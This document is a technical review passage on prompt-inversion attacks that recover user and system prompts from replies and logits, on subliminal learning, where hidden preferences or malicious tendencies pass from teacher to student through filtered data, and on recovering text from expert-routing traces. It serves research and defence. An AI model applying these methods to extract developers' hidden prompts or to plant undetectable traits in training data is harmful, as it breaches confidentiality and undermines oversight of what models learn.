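Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, show why the first few replies help so much. Content that all the replies share probably comes from the prompt, while a detail that appears in only one may be chance. They asked GPT-3.5 to guess the prompt, without training a network. Given one reply about start-up ideas, it included customer service and cybersecurity in its guess, which came from that reply and not from the prompt. Given five replies to the same prompt, it left out such details and captured more of the original request.

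### Why probabilities can be compressed

A reply of 64 tokens comes with 64 lists of probabilities, each as long as the vocabulary. That is a lot of data for an inversion model to read, but the numbers in a list cannot vary independently. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, explain the reason. A model computes a final state h of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

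ℓ = Wh

The results, called logits, are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Every ℓ is a linear combination of the d columns of W, so all the model's logit vectors lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, V is about 100,000, and Finlayson and colleagues estimated that d is about 4,096.

The restriction carries over to the probabilities. Each pᵢ equals exp(ℓᵢ) divided by a sum that is the same for every token, so the sum cancels in a ratio:

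log (pᵢ / p_V) = ℓᵢ − ℓ_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

Here wᵢ is the row of W for token i, and V also labels the last token. Each log ratio is a linear function of h, so d suitable ratios determine h, or a linear transformation of h if W is unknown.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a state h that is a single number, and an output matrix with rows 2, 1 and 0. If h = 1, the token probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log of the first probability divided by the third is 2. This log equals 2h, so h must be 1, and the second probability can be calculated from h.

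Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used this to shorten the input to their inversion model in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). They kept slightly more than d tokens, because some rows of W are nearly redundant. With probabilities from one step, their network recovered 27.0% of prompts to the base version of Llama-2 exactly, about the same as Morris and colleagues achieved with the full list. The shorter input left room for more steps, and with 64 steps the network recovered 51.1% of prompts to Llama-2 Chat.

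| Study | Input to the inversion model | Exact match (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One reply | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one step | 23.4 | 58.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 replies | 21.1 | 56.8 |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1 | 79.4 |

All four rows concern Llama-2 Chat and prompts from the same collection. Nazir and colleagues exactly recovered 60.5% of coding prompts from outside that collection, compared with 16.9% for output2prompt. Later steps help because a model may not use part of a prompt until well into its reply. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only when the model wrote "fear". In a less obvious case, "felt" became recoverable after the model wrote "have".

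The next-token probabilities determine the model's final activations, h, up to a linear transformation, so recovering the prompt from the probabilities amounts to running a very powerful probe on h. These activations evidently retain details of the prompt that hardly affect the next word. But the model can make little use of those details at that point, because the state after the last layer is used only to compute the next-token probabilities.

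### Reusing the model or running it backwards

Two later methods try to use the model that produced the replies. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, propose that a language model's internal space already supports mapping replies back to prompts. They train an encoder to turn replies into vectors, and a frozen copy of the original model generates the prompt from those vectors. With one reply per prompt, and averaged over eight collections of user prompts, the method scored 41.8 on BLEU and recovered 10.4% of the prompts exactly, compared with 35.3 and 4.0% for output2prompt.

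In further tests, the trained encoder appeared to matter more than the shared space. Replacing the frozen model with Qwen2, a model from another family, lowered BLEU only from 35.2 to 33.4. Removing the encoder and instead showing the original model four worked examples lowered BLEU to 1.3.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a new network to predict the previous token. They start the original model from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let it continue for up to 256 tokens, and reverse the results. They train the new network to continue these reversed sequences, then train it further on 400 real prompts with their replies. Given a reversed reply, the network generates the prompt from the last token to the first.

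The method scored 63.1 on BLEU, against 40.6 for the best version of output2prompt, on 100 test prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B with one reply each. Output2prompt did slightly better on cosine similarity, with 89.4 against 86.1. Suhail and colleagues also report an exact match of 64.8, but this cannot be the percentage of perfect reconstructions. Every perfect reconstruction has a token F1 of 100, so the average token F1 would have to be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. The exact match figure is therefore not comparable with those in the table.

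### Different prompts, similar replies

Ye and colleagues note that "3-1" and "1+1" both yield "2", so the answer alone doesn't show which question the user asked. Longer replies rule out more prompts but don't always identify the original. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 prompts, generated 100 texts from each, and searched for other prompts that would make those texts likely. Many of the prompts they found were gibberish to humans, yet in 92% of cases the most effective search found a prompt whose output distribution was closer to the original's, measured by KL divergence, than that of GPT-4's guess.

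One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original, compared with 3.7 for the gibberish. GPT-4's version dropped the request for two ways and added a garden. A reconstruction that looks right to a reader can therefore reproduce the prompt's effects less accurately than an unreadable one.

The gibberish prompts were imperfect substitutes, since their divergence was above zero. Prompts can also differ inside the model even when they give the same next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports distinct internal states for prompts designed to do this.

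Even so, a fairly short description may cover most of what a prompt does. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables with a row for each prompt or other opening text and columns for possible continuations. The entries, based on log probabilities, approximately followed

log P(f | h) ≈ φ(h) · ψ(f)

where h is now the opening text, f is a continuation, and φ and ψ are vectors much shorter than the table is wide. This does not follow from the subspace argument above, which covers only one token at a time. Golowich and colleagues could even approximate a model's reply to one prompt by combining its outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. To the extent that the approximation holds, replies reveal φ(h), and an inversion model has to fill in the wording from its experience of what prompts usually look like.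 In this respect φ(h) resembles a belief state.

Suhail and colleagues directly tested whether reconstructed prompts were equivalent to the originals by feeding them back into the model. Prompts from Li and Klabjan's method shared almost no wording with the originals (BLEU score 2.4). But the replies to them were about as close in meaning to the original replies (cosine similarity 88.8, with a wide margin of error) as the replies to prompts reconstructed by previous-token prediction (88.1).

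### System prompts are harder than user prompts

Most of the results so far concern user prompts, which are easy to recover because an answer tends to repeat the subject of the question. A system prompt, however, may set a tone or a rule that no reply mentions. To get enough examples, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 26,000 system prompts from the names and descriptions of real custom versions of ChatGPT. They then asked an assistant given each prompt to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT.

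On these synthetic prompts, output2prompt reached a cosine similarity of 98.1 and a BLEU score of 36.8, compared with 89.9 and 6.4 on real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. The synthetic prompts shared an author and a template, so the network could predict much of their form in advance. The questions also invited the assistant to paraphrase its instructions, so ordinary conversations would probably contain less evidence of them.

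The high cosine similarities are weak evidence that the prompts were recovered accurately. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, guesses by GPT-3.5 had a cosine similarity of 77.9 but a BLEU score of only 4.0. Li and Klabjan's reconstructions scored 90.1 with one embedding model and 71.2 with another. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the original and reconstructed prompts would produce similar outputs. On one collection of system prompts, fine-tuning raised the cosine similarity from 83.9 to 92.0 but lowered the share that passed GPT-4o's check from 77.2% to 54.5%.

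Ye and colleagues, who used eight replies for each synthetic system prompt, found the widest gap between recovering a prompt's meaning and recovering its wording. A GPT-4o judge approved 94.2% of their reconstructions, but only two of the 500 (0.4%) were exact matches.

Nazir and colleagues' network recovered system prompts poorly even with access to probabilities. After training on the general collection of instructions, it scored 7.7 and 10.8 on BLEU for two sets of system prompts. The researchers attribute the low scores to post-training that discourages models from revealing such prompts. The network's unfamiliarity with system prompts must also play a part, because fine-tuning it on just 50 examples raised token F1 on the first set from 38.3 to 50.7.

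Some instructions affect a model's replies only after a user triggers them. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futurist afterwards. If no one types the word, the inversion model would recover only the historian instruction.

### Transfer between models

An inversion model learns how one language model's replies reflect its prompts, and only part of what it learns transfers to other models. Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on Llama-2 Chat and tested it on GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Exact match fell from 21.1% to between 6% and 9%, and BLEU fell from 56.8 to between 31 and 33, though cosine similarity stayed above 92.

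Networks that recover prompts from a model's probabilities transfer to other models less well than those that use its text. When Morris and colleagues moved their network from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 Chat to the 13-billion one, token F1 dropped from 75.8 to 43.6. Nazir and colleagues found a way to move theirs to Mistral, which has a different vocabulary, but it reached only 37.7, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. They suspect that a network trained on probabilities learns to rely on peculiarities of the model they came from, whereas one trained on text has to learn more general clues.

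Studies disagree about whether chat training makes prompts harder to recover. Morris et al., Zhang et al. and Nazir et al. all recovered more of the prompt from base models than from chat models. Suhail et al. found the reverse for Qwen3, with BLEU scores of 40.6 for the base model and 63.1 for the chat model. Their study used a different method, model and set of prompts, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

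### Recoverable by a dedicated network

These experiments show that many prompts can be recovered, at least in outline, but not that an ordinary language model trained on the same replies would represent the prompt. The inversion model sees the correct prompt for every training example and, in output2prompt, receives all the replies to one prompt together. A model trained on replies alone never sees the prompt and isn't given any indication of which replies share one. It could also take the shortcut described at the end of the previous section and just imitate the style of the replies.

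Ordinary models vary widely in how well they can infer a prompt when asked. When Ye and colleagues fed GPT-2's replies back into it, the resulting prompts scored only 4.75 on BLEU. GPT-4o, after seeing four examples, scored 26.8 on user prompts, and the judge approved 65.4% of its guesses. A capable model can thus infer a plausible prompt from replies it can see, but this is different from having absorbed a hidden prompt during training. To test for absorption, researchers have to train an ordinary model on the replies alone and see whether its behaviour or activations change in a way that depends on the missing prompt.

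## What a student absorbs from a teacher with a hidden prompt or trait

Distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Research on distillation tests whether an ordinary model can absorb a hidden prompt from replies alone. In many of these experiments, the teacher had a system prompt that the student never saw, and the student began to behave as though it had one too.

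### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told the teacher, a chat model, in its system prompt that it loves cats. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt. In one setting, the share of answers naming cats as a favourite animal rose from 9.5% to 39.0%.

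Cloud and colleagues found the effect more reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models than in open models. The effect also appeared when the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Researchers train control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference to check whether training on numbers alone changes which animals a model prefers.

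The preference is very hard to find by reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues gave models hundreds or thousands of the examples to read, and the models could not identify the animal. Training on the same examples still passed the preference on.

The signal exists because a system prompt changes the model's activations whatever the task, which slightly changes the probability of each number. Much of this change is concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the likelihood of each sequence under biased and neutral prompts. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference when the bias was a preference for owls, and 71% when it was a tendency to give malicious responses.

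How often a teacher uses each number can carry part of the signal too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers in a neutral model's replies with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

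Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. It assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀, and that the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step,

d_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

where ε is the step size and L is a loss that falls as the model acquires the trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in outputs, on whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

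d_S = α JᵀJ d_T

where α is its own step size. To a first approximation, this changes the student's trait loss by

∇L(θ₀) · d_S = −(α/ε) ‖J d_T‖²

which is never positive. The student therefore moves towards the trait, or at worst stays where it is, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through a version of this argument for image classifiers.

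A student's starting weights affect whether imitation moves it towards the teacher's trait, as a toy model with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to (1, 2). The student imitates an output equal to the first weight minus the second, which is −1 for the teacher and 0 for the student. A gradient step moves the student in the direction (−1, 1). The first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of this direction with the teacher's change, (1, 2), is 1, so the student moves towards the trait. A student that started at (0, 3) would have an output of −3, and imitation would move it in the direction (1, −1). The dot product would then be −1, so this student would get closer to the teacher's output while moving away from its trait.

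The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, but real students take many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to imitate only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student reached an average accuracy of 55.3% on real digits, where chance is about 10%.

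Each imitation step pointed slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.0075 and was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student imitated the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%. A small but persistent overlap was therefore enough to pass on the skill.

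The theorem also doesn't guarantee the size of the effect, which depends on how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs the student sees. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A narrow conventional network picked up the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate, wider ones less, and convolutional networks almost none. The quantum networks, the study's main subject, reached 95%.

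Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared starting point matters in language models. They trained many students under varied settings and counted those that developed a stronger preference than every comparable control. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The last column includes only the students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect.

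| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |

The last row represents 5,010 successful students, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect also transferred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger in Pythia but is not necessary for it. In OLMo models trained on different data, sharing the initial weights gave no clear advantage.

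### The prompt as a direction in the activations

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher with a system prompt, because a prompt changes the teacher's activations and leaves its weights alone. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an account that does. They measured the prompt's average effect on the residual stream,

v_T = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

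where x is a request for numbers and h is the activation vector just before the reply. They measured the student's change, v_S, by comparing it with the original model while both had the neutral prompt. As training went on, v_S became closely aligned with v_T. For a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed v_T from a teacher that still had its system prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Adding v_T to a model with no trait prompt made its numbers pass the preference on. Resetting the student's activations along v_S to their original values removed more than half of the new behaviour. The student therefore represents the effect of a prompt it never saw, and uses that representation.

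The same idea helps predict which preferences will transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to Qwen2.5-7B did not make the model prefer those animals, and its students did not come to prefer them either.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. When Hadley and Gultepe created a preference by adding a vector to the teacher, students copied that vector. Students of prompted teachers acquired equally strong preferences but showed no match with the corresponding vector. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe obtained theirs by asking the model to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and it failed to produce the preference. The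 two groups also used different models, and a single vector may describe the effect of a prompt better in some models than in others.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) supports Blank and colleagues' findings with a third model, Molmo2. For each of 30 students, it compared the constant part of the change in activations with the shift that the teacher's prompt caused on the same text. The average cosine similarity was 0.63, and students moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction. They behaved roughly as if a weaker version of the prompt were always present, as one would expect of a feature that never varies in the training data.

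### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Each adapted weight matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

where W₀ is the original matrix, α now sets the strength of the update, and r is the rank, which limits how complex the update can be. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 contain about 66,000 between them.

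Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. They varied the rank and found that the effect usually rose and then fell. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen2.5-7B named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
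| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it with full fine-tuning in three models. This would be a serious problem for the conjecture about infrastructure, because developers normally update all the weights when they pretrain a new model.

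*subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right…*, a LessWrong reply, attributes the inverted U to the training settings. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, but under their version of LoRA, lower ranks need larger learning rates. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the preference transferred at low ranks and the inverted U disappeared. With 10,000 examples, rank 256 and full fine-tuning still showed no effect at any learning rate.

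Increasing the data to 250,000 examples let the student pick up the preference at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as its data grew to a million examples. Repetition did not substitute for new examples at high ranks, where 40 passes over 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes over 25,800. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student has to recover a vector from data that reflect it only faintly.

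Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so the effect is not unique to LoRA, although it appears with much less data under LoRA. A company that trains on its own transcripts might have far more than a million of them.

Negative results depend heavily on the settings. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, while Hadley and Gultepe's students, which used the same model, named the teacher's animal almost every time. Blank and colleagues could not produce the effect with plain gradient descent, but Nief and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both did. Results also depend on what is measured. In one full fine-tuning run from the LessWrong reply, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the model began naming cats in its answers.

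Nief and colleagues' second criticism is that the effect depends on context, and the reply does not address this. They trained their Qwen students with the model's default system prompt, which gives its name and maker. At rank 64, students of an owl-loving teacher named owls in 21.4% of answers when that prompt was present, 1.0% when the system prompt was empty, and 1.6% when it named ChatGPT instead.

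The effect depended on particular tokens. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" restored most of it, and switching them on at every other token but not at "Qwen" removed it. When students trained with an empty system prompt, the tokens that mark the chat format played the same role. The preference had become tied to text that appeared in every training example. In a later model, the effects of a missing prompt could likewise become tied to the model's name or chat format, and a test that omits them could find no effect.

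### Related traits often gain more

If a student absorbs a hidden preference, it may not be exactly the one in the prompt. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on teachers with preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, 30 of each. They then measured the change in every possible answer,

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)]

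where z is the teacher's preference and z′ is the student's answer. Measuring only the teacher's own preference would give just the diagonal of this table.

In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's preference. In 508 of those, at least one of the answers that gained more was from the same group as the preference, such as a colour of similar hue. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In a more extreme case, a teacher that preferred vermilion raised its student's log-probability of "red" by 10.89 and "scarlet" by 6.21, but "vermilion" by only 0.16. All four red shades that Zhao and Zhong followed had gained similar amounts by step 50 and separated later.

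The student therefore learned roughly what kind of thing the prompt favoured. Some inversion models similarly capture a prompt's meaning but not its wording. A search for one exact phrase from a system prompt could miss the prompt's influence on a later model.

Early training also shows why controls matter. Before training, the model's favourite colour was blue. By step 43, "blue" had become less likely in the students of 29 of the 30 colour teachers. A researcher who looked at only one of these students might have attributed the drop to its teacher's prompt.

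Zhao and Zhong took the change in activations that each teacher's prompt caused, added a fraction of it to the untrained student's activations, and recorded which answers became more likely. These effects correlated with those of training, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. The correlation is consistent with Blank and colleagues' account in the dispute about directions, but does not establish that the direction caused the transfer.

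### Training a student to act as if a prompt were present

Developers sometimes want a model to behave as if it had a prompt without having to include the prompt each time. Context distillation trains it to do this. The teacher is the model with a prompt s, and the student is the same model without it. For a user's message x and reply y, training minimises

Σₜ D[p(· | s, x, y_<t), p_θ(· | x, y_<t)]

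where y_<t is the reply so far, p_θ is the student, and D measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are.

Ordinary training on a prompted model's replies is closely related to this. If the replies are samples from the teacher, the student's average loss is

E[−log p_θ(y | x)] = H + KL[p(· | s, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)]

where H is the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the gap between the student and the prompted teacher. A developer who trains on transcripts after deleting their system prompt is performing context distillation, intentionally or not, with sampled words in place of full probabilities. The formula explains why the student should copy the prompt's effects on messages like those in the transcripts. It does not explain why training on numbers should change the student's answers about animals,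 which is what makes subliminal learning surprising.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the student gets corrections on its own text. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used this to transfer biases from a teacher's system prompt while the student completed sequences of digits. This method needed far fewer samples than training on a fixed set of the teacher's outputs.

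A teacher's token probabilities can reveal more than its text. A teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a slightly higher probability even in a sentence about something else. Tang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation from teachers that had acquired a preference through fine-tuning. When they removed 43 tokens, all forms of ten animal names, from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. A developer that distils from its own earlier model can use the full probabilities, whereas an outsider who collects published conversations gets only the sampled words.

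### Whether mechanisms pass along with behaviour

A student that behaves like its teacher may still compute its answers differently. The strongest evidence that a teacher's internal details can pass to a student through outputs comes from teachers steered with a vector. Hadley and Gultepe added a vector for cats at one layer of the teacher, and the student trained on the numbers it generated shifted most strongly in the vector's direction at that same layer. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random vectors, which had no recognisable meaning.

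In these cases, the student was a copy of the teacher, so it already had the same layers, and its activations had the same meanings. The added vector was a very simple change. The results do not show that a student would rebuild a complicated mechanism, or that a student with a different design would rebuild any mechanism.

Comparisons of circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task, suggest that a student model often does not keep its teacher's internal mechanisms. In May 2025, researchers compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it. The student had reorganised, compressed or discarded parts of the teacher's circuits, and it often relied more heavily on fewer components. Circuit distillation, a method from September 2025, is meant to preserve these mechanisms. It adds a training objective that rewards the student when matching components of the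 two circuits have similar activations. It outperformed ordinary distillation on tasks such as tracking entities through a text.

The added objective requires the teacher's activations, which a model trained on published text does not have. Similar behavior in a student and its teacher is therefore weak evidence for the stronger parts of the conjecture, such as the idea that a model without experts could inherit something like a teacher's expert routing.

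### What a fixed system prompt could leave behind

The case for system prompts is stronger, because only the prompt's effects need to pass to the new model. A developer that trains a new model on an old one's transcripts, all produced under the same prompt, recreates the main conditions of these experiments. The signal would probably be stronger than in the experiments, because nobody filters out every sentence that reflects the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cheerful tone, the new model can imitate the cheerful replies. Through subliminal learning, the prompt might also affect the new model's behaviour on subjects that the transcripts never cover.

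It is uncertain how strong this effect would be. Most of the experiments fine-tuned a copy of the teacher, but a new generation of models may start from different weights. Transfer between Pythia models with different weights was weak. A new model's training data may also mix one company's transcripts with text from many other sources, and later training may weaken what the model absorbed.

Real system prompts are also more complex than a statement of love for cats. They contain many instructions, some of which apply only in certain situations, and a constant shift in the activations cannot represent these conditions well. Even two preferences can have opposite outcomes. When Zhao and Zhong gave teachers two favourite colours whose effects on the activations pointed in opposing directions, the student's preference for one colour rose and its preference for the other fell, relative to a control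 student, in 58% of pairs. A long prompt might therefore strengthen some of its stated preferences in a later model and weaken others.

The experiments mostly measured students' preferences and did not test whether students could detect that a prompt had caused them. A student can consistently prefer cats without representing the instruction that made its teacher prefer them. Subliminal learning therefore does not by itself explain why some Claude models reportedly referred to system-prompt content that did not exist.

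## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Student models can absorb the effects of a teacher's hidden prompt, but there is little evidence that they also copy how the teacher computes its answers. Expert routing is a good test case because a mixture-of-experts model makes discrete routing choices that researchers can record exactly. Researchers can then test whether they can infer the text from the choices, the choices from the text, and upcoming choices from the model's activations.

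### How a router chooses experts

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard design, known as top-k routing. Let x be the vector that enters a layer at one token position. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W, which has one row for each expert, and adds a learned constant to each result:

s = Wx + b

These numbers are the experts' scores. The k experts with the highest scores form the set S, and only they process the token. The layer's output is

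h = Σᵢ∈S gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈S exp(sⱼ)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two contribute nothing.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b routes each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128 in each of its 48 layers. A routing trace lists the experts chosen for every token at every layer, but not the scores, the weights or anything the experts computed.

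### From routing to text

Different prompts almost always produce different internal states. A routing trace retains only which experts scored highest, but Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) found in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* that most of the text can still be recovered from it. They ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, in 32-token passages, and trained networks to recover the tokens from the traces.

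A small MLP given the routing trace of one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens in new text. A transformer given the traces of all 32 tokens together identified 91.2%, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time.

A simple count shows why a trace can carry so much information. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can convey at most log₂ 35,960, or about 15.1 bits. For 24 layers, the limit is

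24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits per token

By comparison, it takes at most 17.6 bits to specify one of the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The model uses some sets of experts more often than others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of the choices in each of the 24 layers, and the estimates add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 bits per layer. This sum is still an upper limit, because information shared between layers is counted more than once. The first seven layers, for instance, share a lot of information. An average layer's choice carries too little information to distinguish every token in the vocabulary, but the layers together have far more capacity than this requires.

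Routing also depends on context, so not all of that information concerns the token itself. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compare the experts their small model used for the word "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. Of all the experts used in either phrase, 86% were used in only one. With four experts per step, this corresponds to one shared expert and three different ones in each phrase.

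The transformer decoder therefore had two advantages over the MLP. It could use the neighbouring traces to work out how context had affected the routing, and it could learn which words tend to occur together and so guess a token that the trace did not identify. Nuriyev and Kulp did not separate these effects. They could be separated by hiding a token's own trace and measuring how often the decoder still guessed the token from the traces around it.

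Traces could leak when several computers share the work of running a model, because the owner of one computer may see which experts that computer runs. In earlier work, other researchers inferred which experts were used from a graphics processor's performance counters. Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the trace. Replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones made reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure reconstruction from only some of the layers, systematically test longer passages, or try a decoder on a different model.

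### From text to routing

The conjecture about infrastructure requires the opposite inference, from a model's text to its routing. Anyone with the model's weights and complete input can obtain the routing by running the model. The routing is nearly fixed for a given input, although small rounding differences occasionally change which expert is chosen when two have almost equal scores.

An outside network can also learn from examples which experts a model will select. *LayerScope* (2025) mentions an earlier system that predicted experts from token embeddings with a hit rate above 90% on one model. A later language model trained on published text has neither the original model's weights nor examples of its routing, so it would have to infer the routing from its effect on the words.

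Training a model to predict the outputs of a mixture-of-experts teacher provides little reward for representing the teacher's routing. The complete input already determines the routing, so an ideal predictor gains nothing from tracking it separately. By contrast, inferring a hidden system prompt can improve prediction, because the prompt affects the reply but is missing from the visible text. A network with limited capacity might still learn to divide computation as the teacher does, but only if that were an efficient way to make the same predictions.

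*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even exact token probabilities may not reveal the routing. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which one program often generates a model's replies and another trains the model on them. The two programs may send the same token to different experts because of small numerical differences or updated weights.

To see their argument, suppose that a layer chooses two experts. Expert 1 has a weight of 0.6, and the second place, with a weight of 0.4, goes to either expert 2 or expert 3. If experts 2 and 3 both produce the vector v for this input, the layer's output is

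0.6 E₁(x) + 0.4 v

whichever of them runs. If the rest of the computation is the same, so are the probabilities of every next token, and nobody could tell from those probabilities which expert ran. The difference would still matter for training, because an update based on this token would directly change only the expert that ran.

Two trained experts will rarely produce exactly the same vector, and if they agree on one input they will probably differ on others. The argument therefore shows that the probabilities do not logically determine the routing, but leaves open how much of the routing can be inferred from them in practice. Renumbering the experts, together with the matching rows of the router, changes no output, so text could at most reveal which tokens share an expert, not the expert's number.

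Yoon and colleagues measured how much the choice of experts affects the next token. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the experts in the last layer with each of 32 other sets of the same size in turn, sampled from experts with high scores. They compared the probability of the actual next token under the original set and the 32 alternatives.

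The table groups tokens by the average probability under the 32 alternatives. Confident tokens are above 90%, ambiguous ones are at 50–90%, and fragile ones are at most 50%.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens (%) | Probability with the model's own experts (%) | Probability with the best set (%) | Model's own set was best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 51.9 |
| Ambiguous | 14.3 | 77.9 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
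| Fragile | 6.9 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 0.8 |

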